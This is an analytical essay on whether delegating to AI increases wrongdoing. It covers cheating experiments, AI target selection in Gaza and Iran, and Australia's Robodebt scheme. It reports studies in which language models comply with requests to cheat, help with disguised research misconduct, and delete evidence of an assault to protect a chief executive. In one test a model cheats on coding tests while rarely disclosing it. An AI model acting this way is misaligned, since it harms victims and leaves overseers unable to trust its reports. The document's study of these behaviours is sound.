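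When principals wanted to declare none of the income, GPT-4 complied in 61 percent of cases and human agents in 26 percent. Each was fully honest, declaring all of it, in 35 percent. The human agents declared part of it in the other 39 percent, compared with 4 percent for GPT-4. Many people therefore partly followed the instruction instead of refusing it, though some may have been unsure what the principal wanted.

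Even if principals ask for no more wrong than before, more of it happens when agents comply more often. The amount depends on three quantities:

*wrongs done = tasks delegated × share that ask for wrong × share of those carried out*

Suppose people delegate 1,000 reports, and 100 of the instructions ask for full cheating. At the rates in the dice experiment, human agents would carry out 42 of those instructions and GPT-4 would carry out 93. If people delegate twice as many reports because the machine is cheap and always available, GPT-4 would carry out 186. Köbis and colleagues expect people to delegate more often as machines become easier to use. They also note that machines may leave more evidence than human agents, which could discourage some principals.

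A human agent who complies 42 percent of the time is a weak safeguard, and these agents risked losing at most 50 cents by refusing. An employee who might lose a job, or a soldier who might face a court martial, has much more reason to obey. Even without such threats, most of Milgram's volunteers obeyed an experimenter who had no power over them. So the experiments may exaggerate how much protection we lose when an army or a company replaces human subordinates with machines. Still, they lend some support to Renic and Schwarz's claim that soldiers in a cruel system sometimes relent, because many people refused or held back even though they were paid to comply.

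### Warnings that made the models refuse

The researchers also tried three other models on the dice task. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 percent of requests for full cheating, as GPT-4 did in this round, and Llama 3.3 complied with 79 percent. The researchers then tested whether three warnings would reduce compliance. One was a general reminder that dishonesty and harm are unfair. Another said that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the strongest banned misreporting under any circumstances. They put each warning either in the system prompt, where a company gives a model standing instructions that the user doesn't see, or at the end of the user's message.

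Every version of the warning made GPT-4 mostly honest. The three newer models still cheated in most cases unless the user's message ended with the outright ban. In the tax game, where the models were less compliant to begin with, milder warnings in the user's message also worked on every model except Llama 3.3.

An outright ban is hard to use in practice. People who want to cheat won't add it to their own messages, so a company would have to insert it automatically. The company would also have to anticipate each kind of cheating, because the general reminder was much less effective.

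### Newer models

All four models date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the dice or tax experiments on models released in 2026. The closest recent test, *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (Meguimtsop and Acuna, 2026), gave eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1,080 requests for help with scientific misconduct such as fabricating data or plagiarism. The requests came in four versions, from blatant to well disguised. The models refused 85 percent of the most blatant requests but only about a third of the best disguised.

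When the researchers asked whether a disguised request involved misconduct, the models answered yes 91 percent of the time. Yet they went on to help with two-thirds of the disguised requests they had identified in this way. The 91 percent slightly overstates how well they recognised misconduct, because they also labelled about a quarter of the harmless requests as misconduct. But a failure to recognise wrongdoing can't explain most of the help they gave.

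In the dial experiment, vague instructions made it easier for people to ask for cheating. In Meguimtsop and Acuna's test, models were also more likely to help when a request didn't name the wrongdoing. So the instructions people feel least guilty giving may also be the ones models are least likely to refuse.

Warnings worked better than in the earlier experiments. When a system prompt reminded the models of the principles of responsible research, refusals rose from 58 to 86 percent. An instruction to assess each request before answering raised them to 87 percent. Refusals of harmless requests also rose slightly, from 2 percent to 4 and 6 percent. The overall results are encouraging because a company can add such a reminder once, without the user's cooperation. The warnings may have worked better because newer models respond better to them, or because these prompts were more detailed than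 the one-sentence reminders that Köbis and colleagues used.

Models also differ widely from one another. In Meguimtsop and Acuna's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped with 5.9 percent of the requests it had identified as misconduct, and the much older GPT-4o helped with 72.5 percent. Newer models aren't reliably better, though. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares how often 44 model versions broke the rules. It gives a rate of 80 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, and 1.7 percent for Claude Opus 5, which the same company released a month later. The rate was 86.7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in March and 100 percent for its successor, GPT-5.5, in April.

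*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models programming tasks that they could not complete honestly, because one of the tests contradicted the instructions. Nobody asked the models to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts, and nearly always reported the contradiction. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 percent of its attempts. The three models that cheated clearly explained the conflict in only 27 percent of their cheating attempts. Someone who gives a model only a goal may therefore get cheating they did not want, and may never find out.

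### From small lies to hurting people

Misreporting a die roll is far less serious than a missile strike or an eviction. People who cheated in the dice game took at most 25 cents from a research budget and hurt nobody they could see. The tax game is slightly closer to real harm, because the Red Cross loses money when people under-declare. Both kinds of agent complied with requests to cheat less often in the tax game than in the dice game. The rate fell from 42 to 26 percent among people and from 93 to 61 percent for GPT-4. This suggests that agents comply less often when somebody loses out, but the games also differ in other ways, and the gap between people and machines stayed large.

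People's desire to avoid guilt by using a machine could be either stronger or weaker when the harm is serious. They presumably feel worse about injuring someone than about lying for a few cents, so they have more guilt to avoid. But someone who cheats at dice knows that cheating is wrong, whereas a commander who orders a strike or a manager who sues a debtor may think it is justified. Someone who sees nothing wrong in an act has no guilt to avoid, and is more likely to use a machine because it is quick.

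*Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* describes an experiment with a real victim. Participants took part in pairs, and one could order an agent to give the other a mildly painful electric shock in return for a little money. The agent was sometimes a person and sometimes a robot that didn't look human. The researchers studied people's sense of agency, the feeling of causing something to happen. Earlier studies had found that this feeling weakens when people act with someone else. Some psychologists think this happens because we imagine what the other person might do, which we don't do with a simple machine. If so, people might feel more responsible when they give orders to a robot than to a subordinate, because they have nobody to share the responsibility with. That would be the opposite of what the moral cost argument predicts for machines. This reasoning may not apply to chatbots,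 which seem much more like people than a robot arm does.

The evidence is better on whether machines will carry out orders that hurt an identifiable person, at least in simulations. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) told 16 models that they were monitoring staff messages at a cryptocurrency firm and should protect its profits and obey its chief executive. In the messages, an employee finds evidence of fraud and goes to meet the chief executive in the basement. He then writes to a colleague that he is stuck there and bleeding. The chief executive tells the model he has dealt with the employee "permanently" and orders it to delete everything the man wrote that day.

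Twelve of the 16 models deleted messages in at least half of their ten trials, and seven did so every time. Many of them wrote in their reasoning that the man had probably been attacked and that deleting his messages would protect the firm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 never complied. GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the injured man in all ten of its trials.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also one of the models that complied with 98 percent of requests to cheat at dice. A model that readily lies about a few cents may still refuse to cover up an assault, so the dice results are a poor guide to how models respond to seriously harmful orders. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal depended on how obvious the harm was. In early versions of the test, it sometimes complied when the evidence was subtler, for instance when the employee's message didn't mention bleeding. GPT-4.1, which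 deleted the messages every time in the final version, refused when the chief executive openly mentioned murder.

Rivasseau didn't compare the models with human employees, so we don't know how many people would have deleted the messages. The models that refused may also have recognised the scenario as a test, since it resembles a well-known experiment by Anthropic, which makes Claude. When Rivasseau asked the four models whether they were being tested, Claude Sonnet 4 always answered yes and GPT-5.2 usually did. The question may have suggested this to them, so their answers don't show whether they would have refused a real order.

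### Does using a machine reduce the blame?

People avoid doing wrong partly because others might see it, so machines would make wrongdoing easier if other people blamed their users less. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) tested this for advice in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* A decision-maker could take 100 points and leave nothing for a charity, or take 60 and give the charity 40. Some first read advice from a person or GPT-4 recommending one of the two choices. Then 633 Americans learned what the decision-makers had done and could spend up to 20 points of their own to punish them. Each point spent took three from the decision-maker.

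People spent an average of 5.41 points punishing someone who had been selfish without advice, and 4.34 points punishing someone who had followed selfish advice. It made no difference to the punishment whether the advice came from a person or a machine. Those who had ignored advice to be generous were punished most, at 6.12 points. People held an AI adviser slightly less responsible than a human one, and so held the decision-maker who had used the AI slightly more responsible.

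Bad advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth, and AI advice offered no special protection. Selfish participants in this experiment still gained on average, because the selfish choice was worth 40 extra points and the average punishment took away only 13 to 16. The experiment is closer than the dice game to an officer approving a target recommended by software, since a person makes the final choice. But the punishers knew exactly what the advice was and who had followed it, which is often hard to establish outside the laboratory.

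People may even hold a machine that acts for someone to a higher standard than a person. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports an experiment on the dictator game, in which one player divides some money and the other has to accept the result. Participants judged a stingy division less acceptable when a language model made it on someone's behalf than when a person made it. This counts against the idea that using a machine is a good way to avoid other people's disapproval, at least when everyone knows that a machine was involved and whom it was acting for. It is weaker evidence about how users see themselves. The people who turned the dial to "maximize profit" may have cared more about their own opinion of themselves than about what others thought.

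### Machines that can't cheat, and people who can choose

Delegating to machines could also make people behave better. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) treats the effect of delegation on honesty and cooperation as an open question. It describes experiments in which a few players who always cooperated sustained cooperation among more selfish people, and mathematical models in which a small share of machines that always cooperate does the same. Köbis and colleagues cite research by Elias Fernández Domingos and colleagues in which people behaved more prosocially in a game about a shared danger when they delegated to artificial agents.

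Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, work out what might happen if people could choose an AI that is unable to cheat. They use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate, but each does better by cheating the other. For example, both players might get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they both cheat, while a lone cheat gets 5 and the victim gets nothing. Some people are selfish and always cheat. Others, whom Ao and Wu call conditional cooperators, value mutual cooperation for its own sake, which in this example is worth an extra 3 to them. If *p* is the chance that the other player cooperates, a conditional cooperator can expect 6*p* from cooperating and 5*p* + (1 − *p*) from cheating, so cooperating is better only if *p* is above one half. So if only 40 percent of people are conditional cooperators and nobody can tell who they are,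 everyone cheats.

An AI that visibly can't cheat can solve this problem. Conditional cooperators who meet one know they can safely cooperate, but selfish people know they can safely cheat it and take the 5. In the model, people who earn more become more common over time, so the selfish multiply until too few conditional cooperators are left to keep the honest AI in use. Users can escape this if they can refuse to deal with anyone whose AI is free to cheat, though the selfish still gain in some of the model's outcomes. The model is theoretical and includes no data on how people choose between AI systems.

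In a further experiment, Köbis and colleagues let principals choose an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports. Principals preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. A model that refuses to do wrong is therefore a limited safeguard when the principal can switch to another. In Rivasseau's scenario, GPT-5.2 would have refused the chief executive's request and called for help, but the executive could have switched to any of seven other models that would have deleted the messages every time.

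## Does AI target selection increase the number of strikes?

In the delegation experiments, people told a machine what to do, but armies often use AI to suggest whom or what to attack, and an officer decides whether to go ahead. If the software makes targets much easier to find, the army may attack more of them, or it may attack the same number and choose them better.

### From intelligence data to a strike

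Military lawyers call this kind of software a decision-support system. According to *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, it may propose targets or estimate collateral damage, which is the harm an attack would do to civilians and their property.

The Israeli army uses Gospel mainly to find places. According to an Israeli intelligence official cited by the Jerusalem Post, its algorithms search intercepted communications, satellite footage and social networks, and produce the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other military targets. An intelligence analyst vets these recommendations, and those the analyst approves go into a "target bank". The legal journal JUSTICE (2026) reports that legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers later revise the suggestions in a "Target Room". Only a military commander can then decide to use force.

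Another Israeli system, Lavender, gave people a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants, according to unnamed intelligence sources in an investigation by the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call (summarised in Fortune, 2024). Somebody has to choose the score at which a person becomes a possible target, and lowering it can make the list much longer.

American forces use the Maven Smart System, which finds targets by applying image recognition and machine learning to data from many sources. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. The paper also reports that in the 2026 war against Iran, Maven gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. The military combined Maven with Anthropic's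 Claude to find and rank targets, according to Georgia Tech (2026).

In all of these systems, the number of strikes depends on three quantities:

*strikes = targets proposed × share approved × share of approved targets attacked*

AI target selection directly increases the number of targets proposed. It may raise or lower the share that officers approve, depending on whether they trust the software more or less than a human analyst. The number of targets an army can attack depends largely on its aircraft, bombs and crews. If it can attack only 20 a day, it will attack 20 whether its list has 50 entries or 500.

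### Reported counts from Gaza and Iran

The published figures count different things.

| Count | What it counts | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| About 37,000 | People Lavender marked as possible targets in the six weeks after 7 October 2023 | +972 and Local Call, April 2024, from unnamed intelligence sources |
| 15,000 | Strikes on Gaza in the first 35 days of the war | War on the Rocks |
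| 1,000 | Targets American forces struck in Iran in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war | The Washington Post, quoted by Georgia Tech |

Lavender's list had 37,000 names, but that figure doesn't show how many of those people the army attacked. Summaries of the investigation also differ on the number, with the Lieber Institute saying "at least" 37,000 and Fortune saying "up to" 37,000. The 15,000 strikes on Gaza come to about 430 a day, but many of them presumably hit targets that analysts found without AI. The Iranian figure covers the first day of a war, when an attacker can hit targets it picked long before.

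The Israeli army disputes much of what the journalists reported. *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (The Guardian, 2024) describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denies that it is a list of confirmed operatives whom soldiers may attack. The journalists' sources said that officers sometimes spent only seconds checking a name. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, they say the army's use of Lavender reflected how much certainty its commanders required.

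The army does not appear to deny that it uses digital tools to produce targets on a large scale, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). The two sides disagree mostly about how carefully people check the results, and less about volume. Even 37,000 names would not have forced anyone to rush. About 154 people working 40 hours a week could spend an hour on each name in six weeks, which a large army could manage if it wanted to.

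Errors are a separate problem, but they grow with the number of strikes. The journalists' sources said Lavender was right about 90 percent of the time. If that held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. But the army claims in a statement quoted by the NZ Herald that its tools have "minimised collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate.

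In Iran, an American strike on a girls' school killed at least 157 people, most of them students. According to CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, later reporting suggests that outdated intelligence was probably to blame, though many people had suspected AI. Human planners can also use outdated records, but a faster process could make such mistakes more likely if it leaves less time to notice that a building has become a school.

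### Strikes the law allows but nobody had to make

Many critics of Lavender say it picks the wrong people. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a problem that would remain even if every target were correct. Shereshevsky, a legal scholar at the University of Haifa, developed the argument with Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem.

The law of war forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, and attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. It permits attacks on enemy fighters and military objects but does not require them, and armies often leave lawful targets alone. A commander may think an attack would be cruel or achieve little, or may lack the means to attack everything the law allows. Shereshevsky and Shany argue that the law's drafters could take this restraint for granted.

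Shereshevsky illustrates the change with a hypothetical human-led process that identifies 100 lawful targets a year and a hypothetical AI system that produces 50 a day, or 18,250 a year, more than 180 times as many. If the army attacks most of them, it can cause far more destruction than before without breaking any rule. The law applies to each attack separately, so a small number of civilian deaths may be lawful each time and still add up to a very large number.

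Each of these extra strikes would be an additional use of force. The Israeli army's claim about collateral damage is therefore not enough to determine whether total civilian deaths would fall. Even if the software halved civilian deaths per strike, the total would rise if the army carried out more than twice as many strikes.

Shereshevsky worries most about wars in which the two sides hate each other, because moral and practical reasons for restraint are weakest in them. In such a war, a shortage of targets may be one of the few things restraining an army. He acknowledges that this part of his work is theoretical.

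The argument assumes that finding targets was the main limit on strikes. If an army already had more approved targets than bombs, faster searching would change which targets it attacked but not how many. That could help civilians, because planners with 50 options and 20 bombs can skip the least important targets and those next to apartment blocks. However, a commander under pressure to show results might ask for more bombs.

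Lawful targets can also run out. An armed group has a limited number of fighters, tunnels and rocket launchers, and a system that finds 50 targets a day will eventually find most of them. After that, the list keeps growing only if the enemy replaces its losses or somebody lowers the standard for what counts as a target. With a scoring system like Lavender's, lowering the standard may only require changing the cutoff score. The extra strikes may then no longer be lawful, which raises the more familiar objection that they kill the wrong people, rather than the one Shereshevsky and Shany make.

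The daily rate of strikes can also rise while the total stays the same. If an air force destroys in a week the targets that used to take it two months, it has carried out the same number of strikes, and it may carry out fewer if the enemy gives up sooner.

### Do officers approve whatever the software suggests?

People who expect AI to increase the number of strikes often cite automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. Legal scholars including Dorsey and Bo, in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, raise this concern. Güneysu, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, expects operators to follow a machine's suggestions as if they came from "a seasoned veteran". Like Renic and Schwarz, he relies on Kelman's account of authority.

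Psychologists have also found the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is better than the alternative. Shereshevsky says this is common when the stakes are high.

He worked with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross to test which tendency is stronger among soldiers. *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* (2025) describes their plan to show military personnel simulated strike decisions, with intelligence from either AI or human analysts. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports the results. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system.

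Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The gap was widest when the strike was likely to cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky writes that the gap disappeared when participants were given more detail about the intelligence. In the abstract, the researchers report only that explanations reduced the aversion to the system. They found no automation bias.

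This experiment is the most relevant to the question because its participants came from an army that uses such systems in war. It is evidence against the idea that officers generally defer to a computer. But mistakes in the experiment killed nobody, and no superior was waiting for more targets. A commenter on Schneier's post wondered whether people behave differently when they know researchers are watching, and quoted the paper's passage about reports that officers in Gaza approved Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds.

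Soldiers may also come to trust a system after using it for weeks. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. An officer who has checked 200 recommendations and found nothing wrong has some reason to skim the next one. An experiment with a few unfamiliar scenarios can't reproduce trust built up this way.

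Explaining the system's choices to reduce officers' distrust could itself lead to more strikes. If officers hesitate because they can't see why the system chose a target, an explanation may remove the hesitation. That is good when the recommendation is sound and the explanation helps officers spot the bad ones. The abstract reports more thoughtful evaluation, but if explanations mostly reassure officers, a feature meant to improve human control would also raise the share of recommendations they approve.

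Another reader, summarising the paper under the same blog entry, wrote that participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes, as did men and conservatives. The finding about vengefulness fits Shereshevsky's worry about wars of deep hatred, regardless of the source of the intelligence.

### Why other experiments found more trust

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found that people readily deferred to a machine. In two experiments, 135 and 423 participants watched eight images flash past, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random, but when it disagreed with participants, they reversed their decision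 about firing 62 percent of the time in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second.

This made them much less accurate. In the second experiment, their first answers were right 65 percent of the time, but after the robot disagreed they were right only 41 percent of the time, which is worse than chance.

The robot's random objections probably didn't make participants fire more often, though. They may have prevented more missile launches than they caused, because participants were readier to change their minds when they had first seen an enemy than when they had first seen civilians. Automation bias makes people follow a machine's mistakes, including when it wrongly calls a target harmless.

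Holbrook and colleagues point out that the task was also unlike real targeting. Participants saw each image briefly and were only slightly more confident than unconfident in their first answers. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues found no significant effect in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, which used simulated battlefield scenes where software labelled the people and objects on the screen. Those scenes were fairly simple, and participants trusted what they saw for themselves.

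Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones within ten seconds. In the easier rounds, participants could check the answer against a guide. When AI gave wrong advice in those rounds, cadets switched to it about 8 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the researchers surveyed the public three years earlier, and the cadets already knew more about AI.

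The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, but this figure probably exaggerates the groups' algorithm aversion. They analysed 516 cadet rounds, which is about the number of easy rounds with any AI advice. They therefore seem to have included rounds where the AI agreed with a participant's correct first answer, and counted participants who kept that answer as rejecting the advice.

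Some of what looks like trust in machines may be trust in advice generally. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. They then faced an imaginary choice between saving soldiers and saving civilians. The adviser recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, which meant sacrificing more civilians. After hearing this, 49 percent of the cadets with the robot and 48 percent of those with the person changed their answers. Most of them changed again when the adviser recommended protecting civilians.

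Together, these experiments suggest that people defer to software mainly when they can't check its advice themselves. Lavender reportedly produced scores based on phone records and social contacts, and an officer mostly can't check such a score the way they could check a tank on a screen. *Black Box Warfare* is the main evidence that soldiers remain wary even of advice they can't check.

That wariness would have to be extreme to keep the number of strikes down. For example, officers might approve 90 of the 100 targets that human analysts find in a year. If software proposed 18,250 and officers trusted it so little that they approved only half, they would still approve 9,125. To approve only 90, they would have to reject more than 99 in every 100. The experiments measured how people judge a given recommendation, but Shereshevsky and Shany's argument is about the number of recommendations,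 so finding no automation bias does little to weaken it.

### What the same army would have done without AI

Israel's campaign after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 differed from its earlier ones in several ways that could each have increased the number of strikes without AI. Progressive Hub's *Israel's Calculated Bombing of Gaza Reveals Mass Murder Intent* reports intelligence sources' claims that the army greatly expanded its bombing of homes, public buildings and high-rise blocks that were not distinctly military. An expert quoted by the NZ Herald thought the army had also become willing to accept more civilian deaths, and War on the Rocks describes looser rules of engagement.

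The death toll also doesn't show whether the same campaign would have killed more or fewer people without AI. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* reports that, according to Israel's own military data, 83 percent of the Palestinians killed by Israeli forces up to May 2025 were civilians. That makes it hard to describe the campaign as precise, but the report attributes civilian harm to the army's methods and thresholds as well as to its tools.

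Looser rules and better software also multiply each other's effects. In this invented example, the army has enough bombs for every target it approves:

| | Strict rules: 20% approved | Loose rules: 80% approved |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts find 10 targets a day | 2 strikes | 8 strikes |
| Software finds 50 targets a day | 10 strikes | 40 strikes |

A hypothetical army adopts target-selection software and loosens its rules for strikes in the same week, and its strikes rise from 2 a day to 40. The software alone would have added 8 strikes a day, and the looser rules alone would have added 6. The other 24 happen only because the army did both, so it would be misleading to attribute the whole increase to either one. For the same reason, it is hard to separate the view that the software increased strikes in Gaza from the view that looser rules did.

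Without the software, the army might have attacked fewer targets, or it might have hired more analysts. The comparison between Maven and the Iraq war suggests that a rich country can do similar work with enough people, but at much greater expense. The army might also have shelled whole districts because it didn't know where the fighters were. In that case the software would have replaced a worse kind of attack, as supporters of the substitution view would expect. Shereshevsky leaves open whether an army in a bitter urban war would do much less damage without AI.

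The think tank RUSI, in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, judges that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that the speed and scale of AI-assisted attacks can make meaningful precautions difficult or impossible. AI plausibly increased the pace of strikes in both Gaza and Iran, because it saves so much work. But no public evidence shows how large any increase was, or whether either campaign involved more strikes in total than it would have without AI. JUSTICE, which is more hopeful that AI could help commanders obey the law, also acknowledges that the empirical data are missing.

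Armies probably hold much of the necessary data. The most useful records would show, for each target, whether software or an analyst first proposed it, how long people spent checking it, who, if anyone, rejected it and why, and whether the army attacked it. Records from before the software arrived would show whether targets had been in short supply. Faster searching would probably have led to more strikes if aircraft had been idle for lack of targets, but would probably have changed little if there was already a backlog of approved targets.

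If an army gave some units the software months before the rest, it could compare the two groups using difference-in-differences, as Ba and Grogger did in Chicago. The units would need similar missions and the same rules of engagement throughout, which is unlikely in a war. A training exercise would be easier to control. Researchers could give the software to randomly chosen teams, give every team the same aims, rules and supply of simulated bombs, and count the strikes each team ordered. They would also need to record how many bombs each team had left, because if a team always ran out, they couldn't tell whether easier targeting would have led it to strike more.

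## What happened when debt enforcement and sexual image abuse became almost free?

Two civilian cases are better documented than military targeting, where outsiders cannot count the targets analysts would have found without software. In Australia, the government automated its search for people it had overpaid in welfare benefits, a scheme known as Robodebt. On the social network X, the AI chatbot Grok let users alter a stranger's photograph to show her in a bikini by typing a short request under it. In both cases, automation cut the effort needed for one more harmful act to almost nothing. Robodebt took place inside a government with lawyers, ministers and an ombudsman, while the Grok abuse took place mostly among private individuals.

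Robodebt used simple automation, not AI. The software compared two sets of records, divided a sum of money by a number of fortnights, and sent letters. The case is still relevant to actors who use AI, because a process that costs little to run can multiply coercion whether or not the software is sophisticated.

### How Robodebt worked out a debt

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases their benefit on what they earned in that fortnight. Employers report earnings to the tax office, often only as a yearly total. The Department of Human Services had been matching the two sets of figures since 2004. The matching found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, according to the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*. Staff investigated only the 20,000 or so that looked riskiest, because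 checking the rest by hand cost too much.

A discrepancy doesn't prove that anyone owes money. Before Robodebt, an officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, made the employer supply more detailed pay records, according to the overview by the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme (reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). Under Robodebt, the department instead sent recipients the employer's figure and told them to explain the difference online. If they didn't, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period, a method called income averaging.

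Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other half. She truthfully reports no income while she is on benefits. Her employer tells the tax office that she earned $13,000 that year. The software divides this by 26 to get $500 a fortnight, and calculates that she failed to report $500 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work. The department then demands some of her benefit back. Averaging gives the right answer only for people whose pay never varied, and many people on benefits have irregular work. Glenn points out that it sometimes produced a smaller debt than the person owed.

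The new method also reversed the burden of proof. The department stopped using its legal powers to get records from employers, so recipients had to find payslips up to five years old. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months, and some employers had gone out of business. Some letters went to old addresses. According to the Royal Commission, staff deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online. People who logged on could confirm a correct yearly total without any warning that the software would average it. Many also had to pay a 10 percent penalty.

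So the reviews were cheap for the department partly because recipients now did the work, or paid for not doing it.

### From 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week

The department introduced the new method in stages. Glenn gives the figures for the first two, and the Royal Commission gives the third.

| Period | Who did the work | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| Up to mid-2015 | Officers, who could get pay records from employers | About 20,000 reviews a year |
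| July 2015 to mid-2016 | Officers, who applied the new method by hand | 100,000 reviews in total |
| From September 2016 | An online system | About 20,000 letters a week |

In 2016 the department sent automated debt notices to 126,571 people. The older figure of 20,000 is the number of reviews a year. Glenn reports that about 20 percent of reviews found no debt under either system, so the old process must have produced roughly 16,000 debts a year. Even if the new process replaced all of those, about seven in eight of the automated debts were additional.

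This was still a small part of Australian debt collection. Nearly 1.6 million people got a welfare debt notice in 2016, and about 8 percent of them got an automated one. But the scheme grew. In its response to the Royal Commission, the Australian Government cites 220,439 reviews before 2017, another 681,292 from early 2017, and 247,459 under a further version from October 2018. At the old rate of 20,000 a year, that many reviews would have taken 57 years.

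Some of these people had been overpaid and the government was entitled to ask for the money, so more enforcement isn't always more harm. But the extra cases were probably weaker than the old ones. The Royal Commission observed that officers had already reviewed the 20,000 riskiest files for each year, which had probably yielded most of the money. The cheap method reached the people officers had passed over. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those the online system had dealt with.

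A Senate committee report, *Accountability and justice*, estimates that the government raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost $752 million, often through private debt collectors. The Royal Commission also knew of people who had killed themselves after receiving debts, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

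### Why the legal warnings did not stop it

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the Minister for Social Services, agreed that they should develop the plan and work on the legal change.

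Eleven days later, a draft of the proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was required. It left out the legal risk and did not mention averaging. It also said, falsely, that the way the department assessed income would stay the same. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) partly explains how this happened. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at the other department while they were preparing the proposal. The warning did not reach the final decision-makers. The commission found no corrupt conduct by Morrison or three other people it investigated.

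Officials had a second chance to stop the scheme in early 2017, when newspapers were reporting many cases of people with false debts and the Ombudsman was investigating. A lawyer at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging was permissible as a last resort, without citing any law. Officials gave the Ombudsman this advice first. When he pressed for the 2014 advice, they gave it to him with the untrue explanation that the department had since changed the scheme to meet the lawyers' concerns. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that another official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It did not refer her or Withnell for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence.

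Glenn concluded that the debts were accurate given the information the department had. That conclusion is no longer accepted, but his figures on volume remain the best available for the early period. The department resumed the scheme, and most of the reviews came after his investigation. The government did not stop raising debts based on averaging alone until November 2019, after the Solicitor-General, one of its most senior lawyers, had advised that parts of the process were unlawful.

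### The drive for savings

Perhaps politics explains the increase better than lower cost does. The government had come to office in 2013 promising to control the budget. Morrison said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and the package that included Robodebt was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years. The excerpts that Self Employed Australia published show that managers judged the scheme by the number of reviews completed and the amount of money saved.

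The desire for savings clearly mattered, but it needed a cheap method to act on. A department that only wants to save money will review a case if

*chance of finding a debt × average sum recovered > cost of the review*

Suppose the remaining discrepancies would each bring in $300 on average. A minister who wants savings will leave them alone if an officer's review costs $500, but will want all of them reviewed if it costs $10. Averaging made each case cheaper, and it also made cases appear to bring in more because it produced debts for people who owed nothing. A government under less budget pressure might therefore have found the method tempting too.

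The middle row of the table helps separate the effect of the software from that of the rule it applied. Officers working by hand got through 100,000 cases in about a year, five times the old number, because they no longer had to establish what each person had earned. The online system then sent letters at about ten times that rate until the department paused it. Unless the department also assigned many more officers in 2015, lowering the standard of evidence increased the volume considerably before automation increased it again.

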